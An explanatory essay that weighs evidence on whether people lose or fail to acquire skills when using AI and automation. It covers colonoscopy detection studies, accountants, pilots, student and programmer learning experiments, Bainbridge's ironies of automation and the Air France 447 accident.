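A convincing study would test the same people before they used AI, while they were using it and immediately after they lost access to it, and compare them with similar people who never had it. The timing of the last test matters because people may relearn a lost skill within a few weeks, and results averaged over many months could hide the loss.

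### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the colon to look for cancer and adenomas, which are removable growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection systems draw the doctor's attention to possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer. But nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed, so the rate depends on how common adenomas are among the patients as well as on how well the doctor looks.

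Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a trial. The equipment switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years in the profession.

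Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. If the AI caused this drop, it was harming patients examined without it within a few months of its introduction.

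The main objection is that the patients changed. Poland suspended its colorectal screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. But they could not adjust for everything, and they did not know the reason for the examination in more than a third of patients. Zhou (2025), in the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random.

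The results with AI make a change in patients more plausible. On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below their own rate without AI a few months earlier. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raises the rate by about 8 percentage points. So either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were looking less carefully even with AI, or this AI did not help them much. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group have also got used to it. That would be an important flaw, but Zhou points out that whether a trial has it depends on whether its doctors worked both with and without AI.

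The researchers also had no record of withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the colon while drawing the camera out. It is the most direct sign of effort in the data that hospitals usually keep. Shorter withdrawal times would suggest that the drop happened because doctors were less careful, while unchanged times would make a loss of skill more likely.

Critics such as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, also write that the secondary outcomes did not decline significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This is only partly fair. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or by about a fifth, which is close to the proportional fall in the detection rate. The fall was not statistically significant because the number varies so much between patients. The number of advanced adenomas, which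 are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but these are rare, so the study could have missed a moderate decline. Still, if the doctors were missing more adenomas, the additional ones were probably mostly the less dangerous kind.

The drop was also uneven. Five of the 19 doctors were women, and they accounted for about two thirds of the shortfall. Their combined rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which a group that does unusually well in one period, partly by luck, tends to do less well in the next.

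Finally, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades, especially as these doctors kept practising it. They did 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period without AI, so lack of repetition can't explain much of the drop. If the AI did cause the drop, the more likely explanation is the one Budzyń and colleagues prefer, that people who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That would be a real drawback of using AI, but it is not deskilling in the strict sense.

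### Studies that found no decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a single Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms with and without it. The researchers then matched patients with similar characteristics, which left 4,712 patients, half examined with AI and half without.

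The study tracked performance over time with a running total of how far results were above or below the expected rate. A steady decline would have appeared as a downward bend, but there was no such bend for colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was introduced kept improving in colonoscopies without it, and the others showed no significant change.

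This is reassuring about slow decline, and three years is a far better test of that than three months. But every doctor in the comparison had access to AI, and doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could mask some harm caused by the AI. Analysing the trend after installation is also a poor way to detect a sudden drop in the first weeks, such as the one the Polish study seemed to show. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise enthusiastic editorial, notes that the study had only one centre and that developers of the AI system were on the research team. The editorial also misdescribes the Polish result as a fall after AI was withdrawn, mainly among less experienced doctors. The Polish doctors were all experienced and were still using AI on other days.

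A dispute about the Japanese data concerns the most dangerous growths. The doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the patients they examined without AI and 16 in those they examined with it. For high-grade adenomas, which are close to becoming cancer, the numbers were 79 and 72. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, argue that the AI may have drawn doctors' attention away from serious growths and towards tiny ones.

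In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group answers that the numbers are small and that the rates for all advanced growths together did not differ significantly (4.1% with AI and 4.7% without). The cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so doctors would hardly need AI to see them. The group thinks it more likely that the patients differed in some way the matching had not captured, which is the more convincing explanation for the cancers. The percentages in the exchange also make the difference look larger than it is. Okumura's group gives 1.8% and 0.7% for cancers, but 31 cancers among 2,356 patients would be 1.3%. The figures are probably shares of all the growths found, and AI lowers the share of cancers by helping doctors find more small growths.

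The dispute is about the effects of AI while doctors are using it, and is not evidence that they got worse without it. But it shows a weakness in the detection rate, which counts a patient with one tiny adenoma the same as a patient with a large one. A doctor's rate could stay the same even if they became worse at finding the growths that matter most.

Only one of the three studies, a Norwegian trial, removed the AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors at three clinics perform 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The six experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had AI, 26.7% while they had it and 27.2% after it was removed. Three of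 them did better at the end than at the beginning and three did worse. The seven doctors who were still learning also showed no significant change between the first and last periods.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone. That is possible, and in the table above it would point to effort more than skill. Mori worked on both studies, so this is not simply a dispute between rival teams. But the trial is weaker evidence than it looks, for three reasons. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The measure leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres, and the growths that doctors missed in Poland were probably the smaller ones. The statistical uncertainty is also large enough that the experienced doctors' true detection rate after the AI was removed could have been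 as low as about 23%, a fall almost as big as the Polish one.

The Norwegian results also cover months of work after the removal, so they would not show a loss that lasted only the first few weeks. But they make a large and lasting loss among experienced doctors less likely.

There is less evidence outside endoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on deskilling, the Polish one, and none from radiology or pathology. Still, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians in an American survey feared losing skills through overreliance on AI, according to *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026). The article's subtitle is "Early results are in—and they're not good", but for experienced doctors it relies on the Polish study and mentions neither the Japanese nor the Norwegian one.

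Routine statistics are unlikely to show whether doctors are losing skills. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American hospitals for veterans. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the hospitals that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. But the gain was measured with AI available, and doctors' unaided performance could get worse for years without lowering the average detection rate.

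### An accounting firm that withdrew its software

A clearer case of lost skill comes from accounting, though the software was much simpler than today's AI. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. For seven years, its staff had used a program that automated the accounts for fixed assets, the buildings and machines whose cost a company writes off over many years. This work is hard because accounting and tax rules can require different amounts, and small mismatches can build up for years, which makes their source difficult to find. To simplify its IT systems, the firm then replaced the program with one that automated less.

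The accountants found that they had forgotten how to do the work by hand and had to relearn it laboriously on the job. The researchers came across this by chance while interviewing staff about automation in general, when three experienced accountants told them that they were struggling. They carried out 25 interviews in total with 16 people, including managers, the program's supplier and an outside expert.

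Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a vicious circle. Staff relied on the program because it worked, and when no trouble followed they became complacent, assuming that all was well without knowing whether it was. They then paid less attention to what the program was doing, whether its results made sense and keeping up their own competence. As one accountant said of automated work, "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things." As their skills declined, they needed the program more. The firm as a whole became complacent in the same way.

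The researchers compare this to a familiar pattern in which a quick remedy weakens a slower and better one. Someone who drinks coffee to cope with tiredness may put off catching up on sleep, and then need more coffee. Coffee in moderation is fine if the person also sleeps, and the same can be true of software. The danger is that the loss of skill stays hidden while the software works, and in this firm neither the accountants nor their managers had to face it until the program was gone.

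The case is strong evidence that the accountants felt they had lost skill, but nobody tested them before or after. Part of their difficulty may also have come from the heavier workload under the new system. Still, professionals have little reason to exaggerate how much of their job they have forgotten. The accountants' slow relearning also suggests that they had lost knowledge as well as the habit of taking care.

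These accountants had handed over the task almost completely, while the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. That may be why the accountants' loss of skill was so much clearer.

### Which skills fade first

Airline pilots can keep some of the skills their job requires while losing others. Casner and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. Only two said they ever practised flying with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director shows pilots which control movements to make.) None ever practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer, though all had learned to in training.

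The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. While descending towards the airport without autopilot or flight director, they strayed badly from their course in one of 48 assignments and from their speed in seven, compared with zero and four under full automation. They did much worse at navigation. Almost all of them could tune the radio beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which a pilot must give up a landing and climb away, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a navigation error. The pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what to do next, tasks the flight computer normally does for them.

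Some pilots also struggled to diagnose faults. When Casner and colleagues secretly made the altimeter lag, all 16 remarked that something was wrong, but five never checked the other altimeters in the cockpit to find the cause. All five drifted off their assigned altitude.

The pilots thought about things unrelated to the flight about 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating, and 5% of the time when they navigated themselves. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep their skills only if they follow along mentally while the computer works. This fits the accountants' experience, but inattentive people may also make more mistakes regardless of practice.

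The experiment cannot show how much skill these pilots had lost, because nobody tested them before they had spent years with automation. It is better evidence of how the skills differ. The pilots were much better at handling the aircraft than at keeping track of the flight, as the 1971 experiment would suggest. They had practised handling more recently, though, since 11 of the 16 sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on.

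Research on car navigation suggests something similar. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which people who habitually used GPS had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline in it over three years. They also cite a much larger body of work, 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That is a good reason to doubt that technology weakens people's thinking in general, but it has little bearing on a particular professional skill, because someone with an excellent memory can still forget how to calculate depreciation.

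The skills most at risk therefore seem to be keeping track of a changing situation, remembering what comes next and working out why something has gone wrong. Movements practised until they are automatic last much longer. Spotting polyps is probably somewhere in between, because doctors may be able to recognise them for years but can still miss them if they aren't looking carefully.

There is fairly strong evidence, from a direct experiment and from the pilots and the accountants, that people lose skills of the first kind when they stop using them. The evidence that AI weakens the skills of experienced people who still do part of the work themselves is weak. It comes mainly from the Polish study, whose result may have other causes. Neither the Japanese nor the Norwegian study is good enough to rule the effect out.

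A nurse who works with sepsis alerts will probably still be able to take blood and measure a temperature. She is more likely to lose the ability to notice, over several hours and from many small signs, that a patient is getting worse. This ability is also harder to test, and a hospital that checks only whether its nurses can carry out procedures would not find out that they had lost it.

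## Do people who learn with AI acquire the skill?

A nurse who starts work on a ward that already uses sepsis alerts may never learn to notice the small signs of sepsis herself. This failure to acquire a skill is harder to detect than the loss of one, because there is no earlier performance to compare with and she won't feel that she has forgotten anything. In experiments, beginners who could get complete answers from an AI often did worse on their own afterwards, while those who still had to judge for themselves generally learned as much as others, and sometimes more.

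### Why good results can hide a lack of learning

People learn a task by trying a rule, seeing whether it works and changing it if it doesn't. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) describe this process for a beginner reading medical scans, who has to search the image, pick out the features that matter, combine them into a diagnosis and decide how sure to be. Mistakes are especially useful because they show where the rule fails. If a system supplies the diagnosis, the beginner can hand in a correct answer without doing any of this.

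A score achieved with AI reflects both what the person knows and what the system contributes. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) found that customer-support agents with two months' experience and an AI that suggested replies did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no AI. The researchers avoid the term "learning curve" because the agents may have just been following the suggestions. Finding out whether they had learned faster requires testing them without the AI.

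*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and some without AI. According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems than those without AI and did about as well as them on the exam.

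The tutor avoided the harm, which is encouraging. But its students more than doubled their practice scores and learned no more than students without AI, so practice scores can be a poor measure of learning. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought that both AI groups were ahead.

### Fractions, reading and giving up

Even a few minutes of help may affect what people do next. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had an assistant based on GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the assistant the problems and solutions in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. They then removed the assistant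 without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

On those three problems, people who had used the AI solved 57% and skipped 20%. The control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

This comparison was not quite fair. To remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But someone in the AI group could pass this test by asking the assistant. Together with an attention check, the test removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. So the people left in the control group were probably better at fractions to begin with than those left in the AI group.

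The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this. Everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded those who solved none of them. Because nobody had the AI yet, this rule treated both groups alike, and total exclusions were similar (11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the control group). The control group also had a sidebar, which showed solutions they had already seen and disappeared when the AI did. The unaided solve rate was 0.71 after using AI and 0.77 without it, a gap of 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first experiment. The smaller figure is more trustworthy. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was small enough to be chance.

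In the third experiment, 201 people answered practice reading questions for the SAT, an American college admissions test. When they later worked on their own, those who had used AI answered 76% of questions correctly, compared with 89% in the control group. They also skipped 8% of questions, compared with 1% in the control group.

In all three experiments, the difference in skipping was about half as large as the difference in solving. A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so giving up could explain up to about half of the shortfall. The Polish colonoscopy study has the same difficulty, since its doctors may have lost skill or just made less effort. Liu's participants had also learned fractions years before. The experiments are good evidence that people work less well just after help disappears, but weaker evidence about whether someone can learn a new skill with AI.

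Liu and colleagues also asked the AI group in the second experiment how they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly wanted answers later solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the control group, and the 12% who reported not using the AI solved 89%. People chose how to use the AI, and Liu and colleagues warn that these differences in use did not necessarily cause the differences in scores.

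The non-users had practised without help, just like the control group, yet they solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% for the control group. They were probably better at fractions, or keener, from the start, and the same may be true of the people who asked for hints. All the groups had similar scores on the first three problems, but those may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

### Software engineers and an unfamiliar library

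In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a skill that was new to the participants. They recruited 52 software engineers who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Half of them could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used.

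The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Shen and Tamkin did the research. Their paper gives a smaller difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference may be due to chance.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. If so, AI did the most harm to the skill people need to check its work.

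Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI users' screens and sorted them into six patterns.

| How the engineers used the AI | Number of people | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
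| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Asked it repeatedly to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |

The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well as the engineers without AI and were the second-fastest group. This suggests that people can get help without learning less. But the groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own way of working. Curious people probably ask more questions and learn more with or without AI. The group with the lowest scores was also the slowest, so some of its members may have been struggling anyway. The overall difference between engineers with and without AI is more reliable because Shen and Tamkin assigned them at random, though its size is uncertain with only 52 participants.

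This kind of gap may go unnoticed until something breaks. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), novices built an application, and the researchers then planted a fault in the part that fetched its data. The application still seemed to work under ideal conditions. Novices who had used AI without restriction looked for the problem mainly in the visible parts, such as the buttons. They had never had to think about how the data arrived, because the AI's code had worked the first time.

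Shen and Tamkin expect greater losses from coding agents, which can write whole programs from a short instruction, because users don't have to work out what to ask. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that these agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

### Learners who did better with AI

The best evidence that people can learn a skill from AI comes from a large teaching hospital in China, where He and colleagues ran two field experiments on diagnosing lung cancer. In the first, 336 medical trainees with little experience reading scans heard a lecture and then attended a 25-minute video workshop on ten real cases. Half saw the cases with an AI's output: an outline around the suspicious nodule, the probability that it was cancer, and seven features such as its size and location. The others had the same instructor and cases without this output. Everyone then judged 30 new scans,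 with or without the AI.

| | Judged new scans without AI | Judged new scans with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop without AI | 67.8% correct | 75.5% correct |
| Workshop with AI | 71.0% correct | 81.3% correct |

Trainees who had learned with the AI were more accurate even when they no longer had it. The gain was 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.3), so it may be very small. Their assisted accuracy, shown in the table as 81.3%, was about ten points higher than their unaided accuracy, so it would be a misleading measure of their skill.

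The second experiment, with 240 other trainees, found a larger effect. Trainees who had the AI for the first 15 scans got 87.7% of the remaining 15 right without it, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had it. That is a large gain from 15 scans, especially since an AI's prediction, unlike a biopsy, does not establish the correct diagnosis. The result needs repeating at other hospitals and with more scans.

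But these trainees were not just copying the AI. While they had it, they disagreed with it on 76% of the scans it got wrong and only 14% of those it got right. He and colleagues attribute the learning to the scan staying in view next to the AI's output, which let trainees see which features went with which diagnosis. Someone who pastes in finished code may never see how it relates to the problem.

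Learning from the same AI also made trainees' mistakes more alike than they would have been by chance, which makes a second opinion less useful. He and colleagues calculated how well groups of three would do by majority vote. Groups from the AI workshop who worked unaided would be right 73.3% of the time, 6.4 points below what they would achieve if their errors were independent. The shortfall was 5.1 points for trainees who had never had AI.

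An ordinary chatbot can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. On an unaided test straight afterwards, students who hadn't been allowed to use AI averaged 56.3%. Those who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher, and were still 5.1 points ahead a week later.

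The students used the chatbot mostly to explain concepts. Those with access spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, so the AI did some of the drafting and left them more time for the work that the test measured. That may be why these students gained from an unrestricted chatbot and the Turkish students did not. In Turkey, the chatbot could solve the problems for the students, and solving problems was the skill the exam tested.

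Contractor and Reyes also combined their results with those of other randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. The average includes a loss of 0.19 for Bastani's unrestricted chatbot and gains of 0.21 to 0.26 in classes where teachers guided the use of AI. Many of the systems had special safeguards or lessons built around them, so the average is weak evidence of what happens when people use a chatbot on their own.

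### What support agents could do during outages

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software firm. The agents' productivity rose by 15% when they got an AI that suggested replies to customers in text chats. Occasionally the AI stopped making suggestions for a few minutes or hours, which gave the researchers an unusual opportunity to test whether the agents had learned from it. Agents who had only been following its suggestions should have gone back to their old speed.

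During AI outages, agents' chats were about 15% to 25% shorter than before they had the AI, compared with 10% to 15% shorter when it was working. It would be odd if agents worked faster without the AI, and the researchers note that the outage figures are noisy and that different kinds of chats may have come in during outages. The change over time is more informative. Agents who had used the AI for a month were hardly faster during an outage than before they got it, while those who had used it for three months were faster.

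Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start improved in this way. Those who often ignored them were no faster during outages, even after months with the AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that agents learned by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacted. The training before the AI arrived was not very good. It consisted of brief weekly sessions in which managers often just told agents to be quicker.

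The researchers could measure only how long each chat took, not whether it solved the problem, so some of the faster chats may have been worse. Agents also chose how closely to follow the AI, and those who followed it more closely may have been more willing to learn in general. The study is good evidence that months of using the AI did not leave these agents helpless without it, but weaker evidence that they became better at the job.

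### Answers, feedback and effort

The most obvious difference between these cases is whether the AI gives answers or hints. Bastani's experiment is the best evidence on this, because the researchers assigned students to get one or the other. Full solutions did harm that hints avoided. But the trainees in China got an answer for every scan and still learned, so answers are not harmful in themselves; the danger is that they let people finish the task without thinking about it.

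Feedback can prevent this if it is about the learner's own judgement. A support agent saw how customers responded, and an engineer without AI saw the program fail. In Liu's experiments, people who gave a wrong answer saw the correct solution, but those who copied a right answer from the AI did not find out what they would have got wrong on their own.

Learners probably also benefit from attempting the task before they see the answer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment in which students learned more when they tried mathematics problems before seeing a language model's answers. None of the main experiments above compared learners who answered first with learners who saw the AI's answer first. The trainees in China saw the scan and the AI's output together, so a first attempt may help but not be essential.

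The learners' incentives to make an effort also differed between studies. Liu's participants were paid the same regardless of how well they did, and Shen and Tamkin paid engineers a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could. In China, the top 3% won a prize of about $29, and the American undergraduates earned lottery tickets for correct answers. The trainees in China could have simply followed the AI, calling a scan malignant whenever it gave a probability above 50%, which would have taken no more effort than copying code. Few did, and the prize may explain this as much as the AI's design does. A junior employee with a deadline has incentives much like those of Shen and Tamkin's engineers.

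### From minutes to years

Liu's participants used AI for about ten minutes and took the test immediately afterwards, and Shen and Tamkin's engineers had it for 35 minutes at most. Results from such short studies could exaggerate the long-term harm. Some of the drop in performance may be a reaction to losing help without warning, and a student who fails one exam may study differently for the next.

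The two experiments could also understate the effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that when people get used to instant answers, working alone feels slower and harder, so they ask for help sooner the next time. Skills also build on each other, so a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra. Both explanations are plausible, but neither experiment lasted long enough to test them.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled experiments can measure whether people gain a skill, but only on a small scale, while companies' usage records cover very many people but don't show what they have learned. Longer experiments would help. The AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* describes a trial in which junior and expert lawyers draft and criticise parts of patents with and without AI, then do so again three months later.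 Three months is much better than 35 minutes, but short compared with the years it takes to train a lawyer.

Researchers are also finding it harder to recruit people to compare AI users with. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the next, after explicit warnings. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens. The problem is worse for a whole profession, because once every new radiologist trains with AI, nobody can say how well they would have read scans if they had trained without it, unless hospitals tested earlier trainees and kept the results.

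## What happens when the system fails?

Weak unaided skills do little visible harm until the system fails. The harm then depends on whether anyone notices the failure and how long people have to respond. Silent errors probably do more damage on average than outages, because they occur during ordinary work and people who depend on a system may catch fewer of them. An outage can still do a lot of harm in a few hours, and a machine that suddenly hands back control may leave people less than a minute to respond.

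### Outages, silent errors and sudden handovers

An outage is the easiest failure to recognise. A caseworker who sees an error message instead of a risk score knows that they must make the judgement alone, and can usually take some time over it. But they have to be able to do the whole task, including the parts the system normally does before they open the file, such as checking an applicant's answers for inconsistencies.

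When a system gives no sign that it has made an error, a person has to suspect one before any skill can help. A septic patient with a low risk score looks the same on the screen as every other patient with a low score. To catch the error, a nurse must form her own impression of the patient, notice that it conflicts with the score and trust it enough to act. She has to do this for every patient because she can't know in advance which score is wrong.

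In a sudden handover, the machine stops in the middle of a task, and the person has to work out what has happened while responding to a situation that is still developing. This is mainly a danger where machines carry out actions, as an autopilot does, but AI agents are bringing it to office work. If an agent stops halfway through reorganising a customer database, the programmer has to find out what it has changed before deciding whether to continue or undo the changes, and customers may be placing orders in the meantime.

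A fault that the IT department would call an outage can also be a silent error for a nurse. A sepsis alert appears only when the risk is high, so if the software stops running, the nurse may take the lack of alerts to mean that no patient is at high risk.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation of why people are unprepared when automated systems fail. She wrote about industrial plants in which computers ran the process in normal conditions and a human operator watched, ready to take over. Designers automate such plants partly because they consider operators unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to be rare and difficult. Operators also lose the routine work that gave them practice for these tasks.

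Taking over requires skill in controlling the process. When experienced operators change a plant's output, they make few adjustments and bring it smoothly to the new level, while beginners overshoot and the output swings around the target. Without practice, operators lose their sense of how much to adjust and when, so one who has only watched for years may overshoot like a beginner. If that happens, the operator can't tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own corrections. And since something has gone wrong with the plant, it probably needs unusual actions, which take more skill than routine ones.

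Taking over also requires knowing what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge observes that operators who controlled a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They kept in mind what they expected to happen next and what they planned to do about it, which is more useful than a list of readings. Someone who has to take over at once has had no time to build this picture. Training cannot supply it, because it concerns one plant on one day. Similarly, a nurse who has followed a patient's scores for six hours may know the numbers but have little idea how the patient has changed.

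Watching for faults is difficult. Research on vigilance has shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some managers make operators write down the readings, but this doesn't help much because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

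Bainbridge saw a more serious problem when a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better and faster than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously" rather than silently.

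Bainbridge drew on earlier research but did not test the argument as a whole. It fits some decision-support systems better than others. A nurse still sees every patient, so she gets practice as long as she forms her own view. Few patients get worse within seconds. The argument better fits a benefits office where software decides simple applications and passes only doubtful ones to a caseworker. New staff there would see mostly hard cases and have few ordinary ones to compare them with.

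The argument also implies that more reliable systems can leave people less prepared for failure. Users get used to coping with a system that fails once a day, but if it fails once in five years, many of them will never have seen it happen. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The main source is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, which reconstructed the flight from recorders recovered after almost two years on the seabed.

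The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet with two copilots in the cockpit while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes on the outside of the aircraft that measure its speed. When the measured speeds no longer matched, the autopilot and the system that controls engine thrust disconnected. The flight computers also turned off the protection that normally keeps pilots from stalling the aircraft. The copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls.

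The original fault was brief. The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for 29 seconds and the right-hand one for 61 seconds at most. The aircraft would have more or less kept its height without any help. The pilot had to correct for turbulence that was rolling it from side to side, but he also pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, which means that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up.

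A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and he did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later.

The copilots had flown 2,936 and 6,547 hours, but neither had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable speed readings there. They had experienced stall warnings in a simulator, but at low altitude and in exercises where they knew a warning was coming. So the problem was mostly that they had never learned the skills they needed. Some of the airline's pilots may also have lost skills, since an internal Air France review found that some long-haul pilots handled aircraft poorly and had lost general aeronautical knowledge.

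The cockpit displays made it harder to work out what had happened. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the messages listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. The copilot who was not flying spent valuable seconds reading them out. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the long stall warning, and BEA thinks the noise may have kept the crew from recognising the stall warning.

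Two of the signals were misleading. The flight director's guidance on how to move the controls disappeared and then came back by itself. When the stall warning began, the flight director was showing guidance to raise the nose, and the investigators think this probably influenced the pilot. A decision aid was therefore giving wrong guidance, with no indication of the error, during a sudden handover of control.

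The stall warning depended on a sensor whose readings the software discarded whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. Once the aircraft had slowed that much, the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, it started again. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. A pilot judging his actions by the warning would have concluded that he should raise the nose.

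A single accident cannot show how often such handovers go wrong. Other crews had lost their speed readings in the same way, and many of them had also failed to apply the official procedure or had doubted the stall warning, but they stayed close to their flight path. This flight differed in the pilot's strong first reaction, after which the crew had only seconds to diagnose the problem accurately. BEA says that airlines and manufacturers had assumed any crew would first steady the aircraft and then identify the fault. This crew did neither, and the fault was much harder to identify because they had not steadied the aircraft.

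### Does more automation make failures worse?

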